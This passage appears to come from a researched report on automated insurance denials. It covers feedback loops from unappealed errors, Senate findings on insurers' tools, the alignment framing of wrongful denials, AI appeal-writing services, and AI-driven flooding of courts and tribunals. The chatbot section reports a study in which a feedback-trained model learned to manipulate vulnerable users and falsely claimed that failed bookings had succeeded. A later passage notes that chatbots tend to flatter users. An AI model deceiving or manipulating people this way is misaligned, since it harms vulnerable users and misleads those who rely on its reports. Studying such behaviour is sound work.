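According to this argument, an institution judges its software by things it can easily count, such as the cost of each decision and the number of complaints. A wrongful denial that nobody contests costs little and produces no complaint, so it counts as a success. The institution then adjusts the software, or retrains it on past cases, to get more decisions like its apparent successes. Since some people are less likely to object than others, the software comes to deny those people more often, although nobody intended this.

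### How errors disappear from the record

Suppose an insurer's software issues 10,000 denials, of which 2,000 are wrongful. Patients appeal 20 of the wrongful denials (1 percent) and win 16 of those appeals (80 percent). Nobody appeals a correct denial. If the insurer counts only reversals as errors, it will calculate an error rate of 0.16 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

The insurer then retrains the software on these cases, labeling every denial correct unless a reviewer reversed it. This labels 1,984 wrongful denials as correct, because nobody appealed 1,980 of them and the appeals of the other 4 failed. The new version learns to repeat these errors. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the share of wrong labels would stay the same.

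The record can also make the software look better for some patients than for others. Suppose half of the denials go to patients of large hospitals, which employ people to deal with insurers, and half to patients of doctors in solo practice. Each group receives 1,000 wrongful denials. The hospital patients file 15 of the 20 appeals and win 12, while the others file 5 and win 4. The recorded error rate is 0.24 percent for the first group and 0.08 percent for the second. An engineer who fixes the software where it seems to fail most often will work on the first group's denials, although the software wrongly denies both groups equally often.

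The appeal rate determines how strongly this would push the software toward denying people who don't object. In the earlier model of a $400 claim, a wrongful denial gains the insurer $393 if 1.5 percent of people appeal and $397 if 0.5 percent do. Software tuned to save money would hardly distinguish between these groups and would deny both. But the insurer gains nothing by wrongly denying people who appeal 95 percent of the time, so it would save money if the software told them apart from people who rarely appeal. Where appeals are rare, the more likely danger is that the software repeats its errors on everyone.

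### Learning from partial records

Computer scientists study this kind of missing information under the name "selective labels". *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so their behavior is a poor guide to what those denied bail would have done. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision system it is supposed to improve.

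The closest parallel to an unappealed denial is an untested patient. Hospital data often record patients as free of a disease because nobody tested them for it. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) that this hides more disease in groups that doctors test less often. For example, doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on the records might recommend testing women less often than men.

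Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as *y* × *t*, where *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and *t* is 1 if a doctor tested for it. For denials, *y* would be 1 if the denial was wrongful and *t* would be 1 if someone appealed. A wrongful denial that nobody appeals would be labeled 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a correct denial.

The method for reducing the bias starts with a model trained only on tested patients and a separate estimate of how likely each patient was to be tested. It fills in estimated risks for the untested patients instead of zeros, then refits the model repeatedly. In simulations and in a sepsis task based on hospital records, this narrowed the performance gap between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. But the method can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test,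 and an insurer would have the same problem with people who never appeal. Appeals are also less reliable than the perfect tests assumed in the simplified theory, because a reviewer may repeat the mistake that led to the denial.

Repeated retraining can make matters worse. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a model retrained only on cases with observed outcomes can end up as far from the right answer as its settings allow. A lending example illustrates the proof. There are two types of applicant, all of whom would repay, and nine in ten belong to the first type. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can raise the second type's score only by lowering the first type's. If the lender starts out slightly favoring the second type, it lends only to them. They all repay, and retraining on those loans turns the number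 up as far as it will go. The first type then gets the lowest score the model allows, so the lender never lends to them and never learns that they would repay.

The model in the proof is deliberately simple, and a more flexible one would not necessarily rate one group lower because another did well, so the proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a safer procedure, which sets a plausible range for each missing outcome and assumes the worst value in it. Their limit on the error from one round of retraining shrinks as the lender sees more outcomes or narrows that range. An insurer could do both by checking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

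None of this work concerns insurance appeals, but Mello and colleagues raise a similar concern about insurers. They warn that tools trained on past decisions may treat old denials as "true" signals of which care is appropriate. Similarly, if an insurer has always rejected appeals over a certain treatment, a tool that predicts appeal outcomes will rate new appeals as hopeless, and the insurer will see little reason to stop denying the treatment.

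They also warn that errors could enter the data because some models learn from which of their outputs staff accept. If a hurried employee accepts a mistaken output, the model is trained to treat it as correct. These warnings are based on how such tools work, not on measurements of their effects.

### What the Senate found in insurers' files

The best direct evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and focused on nursing and rehabilitation care after a hospital stay.

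In December 2022 a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how naviHealth could use machine learning. One aim was to use data on past appeals to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. At a follow-up meeting in January 2023, they asked whether machine learning could flag cases similar to those patients had appealed, and what the company could do during clinical review to "change the outcome of the appeal".

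The emails can be read innocently. The group's stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", and much of the discussion was about collecting complete medical information at the start. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests came through a different online portal, which was more likely to leave gaps that staff had to fill later. If missing records were causing denials that the company then had to reverse, fixing the forms would help patients too.

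The subcommittee's staff drew the less favorable inference that the company may have been trying to get decisions right in the cases patients were likely to appeal, rather than to reduce wrongful denials in general. The suspicion is reasonable and closely matches the argument about misalignment, except that here people would have chosen the target. But the emails record plans and questions, and don't establish that UnitedHealthcare built the tool. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*, the company said the report "mischaracterizes" its clinical practices and ignores federal criteria that demand closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

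Later figures give little sign that such a tool was working. If UnitedHealthcare had learned to avoid denying patients who were likely to appeal and win, there should have been few successful appeals. In a letter to the company, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) reported that it had reversed 99.7 percent of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed, based on data from June 2024. The overturn rate isn't conclusive, because it doesn't measure how many patients appealed. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare which predictive technologies it uses and how it keeps them from unduly influencing its clinicians.

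CVS also planned to forecast the volume of appeals, which a March 2020 presentation listed as a "top priority", but it never put the model into use. A forecast like this could also serve an ordinary purpose, such as deciding how many people to hire.

A different CVS project provides better evidence that an insurer's past decisions can become the standard for judging a model's accuracy. In 2019 the company developed a model to approve hospital and nursing facility stays automatically. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later requests. CVS counted a "mistake" whenever the model approved a request that staff thought the company should have denied. The model's approval of a stay therefore counted as a mistake even when the staff had been wrong to deny it.

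CVS tried two settings on nearly half a million requests from Medicare Advantage members:

| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | About $3.6 million saved |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | More than $400,000 lost |

The net result compared what CVS saved on staff time with what it spent on care approved by "mistake", but did not include what patients lose when they are wrongly denied care. The mistake rate for nursing and rehabilitation stays was 5.2 percent. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of those requests, compared with 12.2 percent across the company's Medicare Advantage business.

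This is a documented case of an institution judging a model by the institution's own past decisions and costs. The harm the model could do was limited because it could only approve requests, and a person reviewed the rest. CVS first used it to analyze data, and it began approving real requests only in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities.

UnitedHealthcare judged one of its tools in a similar way. In early 2021 it tested an "auto authorization model". According to the minutes of an internal committee, handling was faster and denials increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That explanation may be right, but a full test of accuracy would also have to count the requests that reviewers had wrongly refused. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

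The documents support the early steps of the argument fairly well, since insurers measured their tools by savings and past decisions. They also show that two insurers were interested in predicting appeals, but they contain no example of software that learned to deny the people least likely to object.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to nursing home residents 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Many residents are frail and may struggle to appeal, but they also already live with some nursing help, which might lead any reviewer, human or software, to refuse them more often. The inspector general recommended that Medicare find out why the rates differ.

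### A chatbot that learned whom to target

A chatbot experiment provides stronger evidence that software can learn to single people out without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use or theft. When every user rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, it soon learned to do so, despite its earlier safety training.

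The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognize them from background details suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

In another setting, the chatbot failed to book a ticket, but the user couldn't see the error, just as the woman in Colorado couldn't see the mistake in her food stamps. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because honest reports of the failure earned poor ratings.

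The comparison with insurance is limited because all the users were simulated and the vulnerable ones actively rewarded the harmful behavior. A claims system would get a much weaker signal from the absence of an appeal, and it might have no information that shows who is likely to appeal. The experiment makes unintended targeting plausible, but it doesn't show how often this happens in systems that decide claims.

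### Aligned with whom?

Even if an insurer's software did learn to deny people who don't object, whether it is misaligned would depend on whose goals count. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others, and *socially aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

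In one of their examples, a developer wants a hiring program free of racial bias and removes race from the data, but the program infers it from names and addresses, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, a developer builds a system to keep people using a social network, learns that it increases political polarization and leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what its operator wants.

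Judging denials requires a third standard between these two, the terms of the policy or statute. A "wrongful denial" is one that violates those terms. A decision can satisfy the deployer and fail one or both of the other standards.

| Decision | What the deployer wants | What the policy or statute says | What serves the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant approval of necessary, covered care | Met | Met | Met |
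| Refusal of necessary care that the contract excludes | Met | Met | Failed |
| The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Met | Met, according to the courts until 2019 | Failed |
| A cheap wrongful denial that nobody appeals | Met, if the aim is to save money | Failed | Failed |

The condition in the last row matters because two insurers with different goals could run the same program and issue the same denials. Korinek and Balwit divide the operator's task into working out a goal, conveying it to the system and getting the system to carry it out. If an insurer sincerely wants correct decisions but measures correctness by counting reversals, it has conveyed the wrong goal, and its software is misaligned even with its owner. When another insurer cares about errors only if they cost money, the software does what the insurer wants, and the conflict is with patients and the law.

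The remedies differ, however. The first insurer should welcome a better measure of its errors, but the second has no reason to adopt one unless someone forces it to. This is why Korinek and Balwit look mainly to governance, rather than engineering, for solutions to social misalignment.

### Old incentives and human responsibility

No one seems to have argued at length for or against calling wrongful denials misalignment. Korinek and Balwit's idea of social alignment easily covers such denials, but they take their examples from other areas. Mello and colleagues describe the feedback problem without calling it misalignment. Objections to the label therefore have to come from related work.

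One objection is that the problem is an old conflict of interest and has little to do with AI. The Senate's documents support this. In 2022 CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of hospital and nursing facility stays had saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Approving as many as 174,000 requests automatically would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. This difference would give a company more reason to pursue denials than automatic approvals, even without a learning algorithm. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that emphasized the cost of that care. The subcommittee had no evidence that predictive software caused the rise.

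Some writers would accept the point and still call the imbalance misalignment. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* applies "alignment" to an economic system in its title, and opens with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the earth into paperclip factories. But if the term is that broad, it no longer identifies anything special about automated denials.

Learning software could introduce a policy that nobody chose. A manager who wants to deny people unlikely to appeal has to tell someone, and investigators may later find the email, but a retrained model could develop the same practice without any instruction for them to find. This possibility is the strongest reason to treat the problem as one of AI alignment, but it is also the part of the argument with the least evidence.

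Another objection is that "misalignment" makes a company's choices sound like a technical accident. Somebody decided to count a denial as an error only if it was reversed. Cigna expected few patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so it could not reasonably treat a small number of reversals as proof of accuracy. In Australia, officials chose to keep using Robodebt's method after repeatedly losing at the tribunal.

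Legal writing on AI and insurance tends to focus on the company's conduct. Schwarcz's *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026) argues that insurers inflict a distinct injury when they deny or delay claims without meaningful human review or an adequate explanation. He contrasts this with traditional bad faith law, which mostly concerns whether the insurer wrongfully withheld or delayed money it owed. Mello's *Denial* (2024) likewise describes algorithms going wrong when humans fail to provide the expected protection against error. The objection is a sound warning that people might use the word "misaligned" to excuse the company. But Korinek and Balwit also want society to enforce existing norms on those who develop and operate AI, so calling a system misaligned doesn't have to excuse its owner.

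AI may reduce wrongful denials as well as speed up approvals, for example by catching missing documents before they cause a refusal. Predictive tools can already flag the denials most likely to be overturned on appeal, according to Stanford Health Policy, and an insurer could reconsider those before sending the denial letters.

Whether this helps the people who never appeal depends on what the tool predicts. Suppose two patients would each have an 80 percent chance of winning an appeal, but the first has a 50 percent chance of filing one and the second has a 1 percent chance. An insurer that wants to correct its errors would use the 80 percent figure and reconsider both denials. An insurer that wants to avoid reversals would multiply the two chances, get 40 percent for the first patient and 0.8 percent for the second, and reconsider only the first denial.

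## AI tools that write appeals

An insurer risks little by overlooking patients who almost never appeal, but the risk grows if software can write an appeal in minutes. Bryan Kopsick, a 30-year-old golf caddy with Crohn's disease, a painful inflammation of the bowel, had taken Remicade since he was 12. When his insurance changed on January 1, 2026, UnitedHealthcare wanted him to try cheaper drugs first, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). Kopsick turned to Claimable, a startup that uses AI to write appeals. The insurer reversed the denial the same day, a result that PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* calls rare.

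### From the denial letter to the appeal

These tools start with the denial letter. A user of Fight Health Insurance, a free service, scans the letter and software turns the image into text, as Healthcare Economist's *AI Health Insurance Technology* (2024) explains. The process also removes the patient's name and address. The user can add an account of what happened and upload plan documents.

The tool then has to identify the insurer's stated reason for the denial, because that determines what the appeal must prove. If the insurer called a drug experimental, the letter needs to cite studies showing that the drug works. If the insurer wants the patient to try a cheaper drug first, a requirement called step therapy, the letter should list the drugs the patient has already taken and explain why each failed. Claimable asks about earlier treatments in a questionnaire.

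Next, the tool searches for plan terms, laws, medical studies and past rulings relevant to the stated reason for the denial. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then turns them into an argument. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives an example from Semuels in which an insurer won't cover an MRI until the patient has had an X-ray. If a California regulator has already overturned a similar denial, the tool can reuse the regulator's wording.

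Veigulis, Claimable's chief AI officer, says that AI does all of the writing and that staff step in only if there is a problem. Other AI models check the draft for errors before the patient reviews it, Veigulis says in *Revealed*. Claimable then faxes the appeal, mails a tracked copy, requests a 72-hour decision in urgent cases and reminds the patient to follow up. Other services write the letter but don't send it. Patients who use Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, must file the appeal themselves or have their doctor do it, according to CareYaya, a company with the same founder.

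### Who pays for the tools

| Service | Price to the patient | What it covers | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterforce Health | Free | Denied claims and large medical bills | Public and university supporters |
| Claimable | About $40 to $50 per appeal | 28 conditions and 90 treatments in April 2026 | Investors and drugmakers |
| Fight Health Insurance | Free, with an optional $5 fax | Appeals and prior authorization requests | Medical practices |

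Counterforce developed its system with support from the National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). It also powers Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*, a free tool for cancer patients that adapts the appeal letter to the patient's type of coverage and stage of appeal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that Fight Health Insurance earns its money from medical practices.

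Claimable covers a limited list of treatments because its software uses only a curated set of studies, laws and past appeals. Adding a condition used to take months and now takes days, according to PYMNTS. The company has raised $10 million and signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal for patients whose insurers refused their treatments. One early investor told Bloomberg that selling letters to individual patients doesn't work at scale.

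Drugmakers could pay for many appeals that patients would never file on their own. But they will help patients who were refused a profitable drug, since they have no reason to help someone appeal over a $350 blood test. Some of those drug refusals are correct, because a cheaper drug can work just as well.

A general chatbot can also draft an appeal, often for free, though the patient has to supply the documents and ask for the right things. Veigulis says Claimable's specialized system is far more effective than ChatGPT, but it is his own product and he offers no comparison of results. People who want more help can pay a company such as Sheer Health, which, according to POZ, answers billing questions for free using AI and human staff and charges to handle a denied claim.

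Doctors and hospitals have their own tools. GZERO Media's *Your new insurance advocate is AI* describes doctors who write appeals in minutes with Doximity GPT, a chatbot designed to meet medical privacy rules. One told the New York Times that he asks for letters four times longer so that the insurer has to spend more time on them. Hospitals can recover the cost of such software from the denied bills it helps them collect. These tools may help patients more than the consumer services do, since lack of staff time is one of the main reasons doctors give for not appealing.

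### What the success rates count

About 4,000 patients had used Claimable by April 2026, and about three in four had their denials reversed, according to Awesome Capital (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The company has also reported success rates of 80 percent for its pilot, over 85 percent in IBTimes UK's *Claimable*, and 87 percent in Corridor Business Journal's *AI-powered platform helps patients fight denied insurance claims*. Claimable at first accepted only recent denials related to autoimmune disease or migraine, so its rate may have fallen as it took on other conditions.

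Counterforce has claimed a success rate of over 70 percent. The podcast ShiftShapers compares this with a national average of 40 to 50 percent, and CareYaya attributes the 70 percent figure to the tool's test version. *Tech engineer's side project helps people appeal healthcare denials* (Best of AI, 2024) reported that Fight Health Insurance had more than 1,000 users within months of its launch but no clear success rate, because insurers were still replying.

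A 75 percent success rate is more than twice the 34 percent of appealed denials that marketplace insurers overturned in 2024, but lower than the 80.7 percent in Medicare Advantage. In New York, the share of appealed denials that were overturned rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, and the rate varied widely by type of claim, according to Healthcare Dive. A service whose success rate stayed the same could therefore have been much better than average in 2019 and only somewhat better now.

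A company that chooses which denials to take on can have a high success rate even if its letters are ordinary. Suppose it takes only denials of well-established drugs, and those patients win 70 percent of the time with a letter from their doctor. If the company wins 75 percent, its letters add 5 percentage points, but its advertising could truthfully compare 75 percent with a national average of 45 percent. Selection can also hide a benefit if a service attracts people whose cases are harder than average. Joani Reisen, for example, had already lost two appeals over her ADHD medication when she sent Pennsylvania's insurance regulator an 11-page letter generated by Counterforce, and won.

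A success rate also doesn't capture the increase in appeals, which may be the main benefit. Suppose 100 people use the service in the example, and 60 would have appealed anyway. Without the service, those 60 would win 42 appeals and the other 40 people would win none. With it, the 100 users win 75. Better letters account for only 3 of the 33 additional wins, and the other 30 come from people who would otherwise not have appealed.

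Outside pressure can matter as much as the letter. Claimable sometimes sends appeals to executives, politicians and journalists. NBC News' *AI is helping patients fight insurance company denials* describes a patient named Nixdorf, who used AI to write an appeal after her insurer, Premera, refused to cover a drug. Her letter also went to North Carolina's governor, its attorney general and several federal agencies. Premera approved the drug two days later and apologized for her nine-month wait. An insurer may respond this quickly to a governor's office even if the letter is mediocre, and the tactic could become less effective if thousands of patients use it.

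### Good letters, unknown results

Researchers could measure a tool's effect by offering it to a random half of a group of patients who were denied coverage, then comparing approval rates between the halves, including patients who never appealed. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for insurance appeals. Most studies instead grade the letters the tools write.

The largest of these, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026), tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45 invented cases in five medical specialties. The letters were initial requests for approval, but they had to make much the same argument as an appeal. All three models averaged more than 97 percent of the available points for accuracy, argument and structure. They were less reliable at including administrative details. About half of the letters from Claude and Gemini included billing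 codes, and none of GPT-4o's did. Only 12 of the 135 letters stated how long the approval should last.

The models weren't given each insurer's likely objection, so they had to predict it. In cases where the objection concerned step therapy, GPT-4o fully addressed it only half the time, while the other two models did so about nine times out of ten. An appeal is easier in this respect, because the denial letter should state the reason. These models are now dated, and newer ones probably do better. Awan and Raza acknowledge that a high grade doesn't guarantee approval, and they call for a randomized study.

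The quality of the letter may not matter much. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which presents a data set for predicting the outcome of appeals, mentions that some reviewers barely consider the letters. If so, a patient may win because an appeal makes somebody look at the medical records again, and two sentences from a free chatbot could work as well as an eleven-page letter. But the details in the letter are probably essential when an insurer demands proof that cheaper drugs failed.

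### Lawsuits written with AI

Better evidence on results comes from lawsuits that people file without a lawyer, or *pro se*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from fiscal year 2008 through 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers filed 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 16.9 percent afterward. Their share was almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the data.

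The timing alone can't prove that AI caused the increase, so Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The complaints came from civil rights and "other statutory" cases, two categories in which self-representation had risen sharply. The method ranks each complaint on how uniform its sentence lengths are, how often it uses words that AI favors, and how varied its vocabulary is. It flags a complaint if its average rank is above roughly the 75th percentile.

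Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT existed, so the method flags some older complaints too. After subtracting that earlier rate, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9 percent of the newer complaints written without a court template show signs of AI. For complaints on a template, which leaves less room for AI's style, the figure is 4.3 percent. The share of flagged complaints rose closely with ChatGPT's user numbers, which suggests that the method does detect AI use. But it can't identify individual users, and it will miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

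The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But they did worse in court:

| Closed cases, complaints written without a template | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

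The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, since 6.4 percent represents only 3 wins in 47 judgments. The other two gaps are statistically significant, but timing may explain part of them. AI use grew over the period, so flagged cases were probably newer on average. A recent case appears among the closed ones only if it ended quickly, often through early dismissal. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending and that the results could change as they close.

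If the gap is real, there are several possible explanations. AI may add citations without supplying the specific facts that federal courts require. Easier drafting may bring in weaker cases that people would previously have dropped. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a poor claim is a good one. The study can't separate these explanations, and only the first would mean that AI makes a given case worse. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others, which fits with AI bringing in new plaintiffs.

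The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that AI harms the people who use it. Suppose 100 people used to sue and 10 won. AI then leads another 100 people with weaker cases to sue, and 4 of them win. The success rate falls from 10 to 7 percent, but four more people have won. Those four wins have to be weighed against the time and possible filing fees that the other 96 spent on losing cases, and the extra work for the courts.

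Insurance appeals differ from these lawsuits in ways that should favor the patient. A plaintiff has to show that the court has jurisdiction and that the facts support a legal claim, and a judge can end the case before the other side responds. A patient appealing over medical necessity usually has a doctor's recommendation, the insurer's stated reason for the denial, and medical records that a reviewer can check. In the main public data, insurers reverse a third or more of appealed denials, while plaintiffs without lawyers win fewer than one in ten judgments. Still, the study gives reason to expect that as AI increases the number of appeals, some will be weaker, and that a polished letter won't make up for missing evidence.

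### What AI removes and what it leaves

AI helps most with finding the rules and writing the letter. A tool could have found the passage on external review in Teressa Sutton-Schulman's insurer's booklet and drafted much of her long appeal in minutes. GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step* offers to translate a denial letter into plain English for free, including the deadline and the possibility of outside review, and charges $5 or $20 for help with the appeal. Awan and Raza suggest that AI could replace 20 to 30 minutes of a doctor's writing with 5 to 10 minutes of checking, though they didn't measure this.

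Appealing a denial takes more than writing a letter. The American College of Rheumatology advises patients to confirm that the insurer received the appeal, log every call and keep track of deadlines. Claimable's tracked mail and reminders help with this, and Counterforce has demonstrated a voice assistant called Maxwell that is meant to phone insurers. An assistant that waits on hold would save patients time, but it can't make the insurer answer sooner or find a lost letter. ProPublica's *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim* generates a request for the claim file in a few steps, but the patient still has to wait for the file.

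AI can't supply missing medical evidence. Even with it, someone would have had to obtain the medical records and psychiatrists' letters that Sutton-Schulman used. If a doctor never recorded why a cheaper drug failed, the software can only flag the gap. It also can't shorten the time the law gives insurers to decide. While they wait, patients still go without treatment or pay the bill themselves. Neal Shah, Counterforce's co-founder, told CityView that "the letter isn't where the game ends," although he said his tool saves families hours of research and writing.

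The remaining costs determine which denials become worth appealing. In the earlier example, a patient would spend ten hours, worth $250, on an even chance of saving $400, which is worth $200. If a tool cuts the work to four hours, the appeal becomes worthwhile because it costs $100, or $150 with a $50 fee. For a bill of $135, roughly what Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test, an even chance is worth about $68. A $50 fee would use up most of that, and even with a free tool the whole appeal would have to take less than three hours. AI has therefore made appeals much more attractive for expensive drugs than for the small claims that automation made cheap to deny.

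### False citations, privacy and people without the tools

A language model can cite a study that doesn't exist, or a real one that has nothing to do with the case. *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (2024) found that doctors considered AI drafts useful but every model tested was poor at supporting its claims with relevant literature. By September 2025, the problem was smaller. For *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting kidney drugs, and reviewers rated the reasoning strong in 26. One letter cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a drug that lowers phosphate, and another cited data on the wrong drug. Six had errors in the diagnosis codes, mostly the wrong stage of kidney disease.

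A kidney specialist would catch these mistakes, but most patients wouldn't. Shah says Counterforce's tool never invents information and has to cite its facts. Awan and Raza likewise found no invented clinical facts in their 135 letters, although they checked only five in full detail and had given the models complete case histories. Real patients' records often have gaps, which a model may fill with something plausible. A false statement could make a reviewer doubt the rest of the letter, so the patient's doctor should ideally read it before it goes out.

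Patients also have to give these tools sensitive records. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly applies to insurers, health care providers and the companies that work for them, and generally doesn't protect what a patient types into an ordinary chatbot. Claimable says it complies with HIPAA, and GetMyYes says it normally deletes guests' files within 24 hours and never uses them to train AI. Fight Health Insurance removes the patient's name and address, which helps, but a rare diagnosis and a detailed history can still identify someone. Some patients deliberately give up some of their privacy by copying their appeal to journalists and politicians to put pressure on the insurer.

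So far, few of the people who could use these tools seem to. Claimable has had 4,000 users since its launch, equivalent to about 1.5 percent of the appeals marketplace patients filed in 2024 alone. Many patients aren't sure they can appeal, and people who don't know appeals exist are unlikely to search for software that writes them. Patients who are very ill, have no internet access or read little English may also need help using these tools.

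No public data show which patients use the tools, but the federal lawsuits provide indirect evidence. Poor plaintiffs can ask the court to waive the filing fee. The share of people without lawyers who received a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterward, and AI-flagged complaints were not significantly more likely than others to come with a waiver. Self-representation grew mainly among people who could pay the fee. If insurance appeals follow the same pattern, AI could widen the gap that Yaver found between richer and poorer patients, even when the software is free.

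## What happens when appeals become cheap and numerous

The 4,000 patients who have used Claimable are too few to trouble American insurers, but a large rise in appeals could overwhelm the people who have to decide them. If a tribunal can close 100 cases a day and receives 110, its backlog grows by only 10 a day but reaches 2,500 after 250 working days. Someone who files then will wait 25 working days before anyone opens the case. If filings later fall back to 100 a day, the wait stays at 25 days, because the tribunal has no spare capacity to work through the backlog.

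Longer cases add nearly as much to the backlog as extra cases do. If the tribunal receives 100 cases a day but each takes 10 percent longer to decide, it closes about 91 a day and ends the year roughly 2,300 cases behind. If it receives 110 of these longer cases a day, it ends the year almost 4,800 behind.

The British tribunal that hears benefit disputes had 129,000 open cases in the spring of 2026, more than a year's work at the rate it was closing them. Strong and weak cases wait in the same line.

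### Eighty-four suspected floods

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for *agentic flooding* in 12 countries. By their definition, flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, because most can now use tools such as web search.

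The search covered 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax and the courts. The researchers used a language model to list 2,288 services that might be experiencing a surge in demand and to look for evidence on nearly all of them. One researcher then decided which to keep. A service qualified if AI could plausibly have made it easier to use, if demand had changed in a way that fit this explanation, and if an official or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

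Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. In 87 percent of all the cases, the cause was that AI had made text easier to produce. People had a language model write a complaint, a lawsuit or a request for documents, and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Both changes occurred in half of the cases.

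Fewer than one in twenty of the candidate services qualified, but that share doesn't measure how common flooding is. The model searched for likely cases, and candidates most often failed to qualify because nobody had publicly blamed AI for the surge. Officials also recognize a chatbot's style more easily in a long letter than in a short online form, so the 87 percent may partly reflect what they can notice.

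Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and some services were getting busier before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how much of any increase AI caused. But they argue that for AI to have played no part, officials in many countries and services would all have to be mistaken. This argument is fairly persuasive, although an agency with a backlog may find it easier to blame chatbots than its own staffing.

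The most serious cases involved courts and disputes over tax valuations, where a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of filing used to keep numbers down. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. People now contest costly refusals more often because doing so has become easy, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

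### Australia's Fair Work Commission

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Workers who lose their jobs can ask it for a remedy for unfair dismissal or bring a "general protections" claim, which alleges that the employer acted for a forbidden reason, such as discrimination. Software makes few of the employers' decisions that the commission deals with, but many applicants, like patients appealing a denial, have never been through the process before, have no lawyer and face an organization with more experience.

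| Year to June | Applications | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year before 2023–24 | 30,000 to 31,000 | |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 | At least 30% |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 | 10% |
| 2025–26 | 53,000 to 54,000 (estimate) | 20% to 23% |

The estimate for 2025–26 is from Justice Adam Hatcher, the commission's president, as reported in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). It looks about right, since the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications by the end of April, and two more months at that pace would bring the total to about 52,800.

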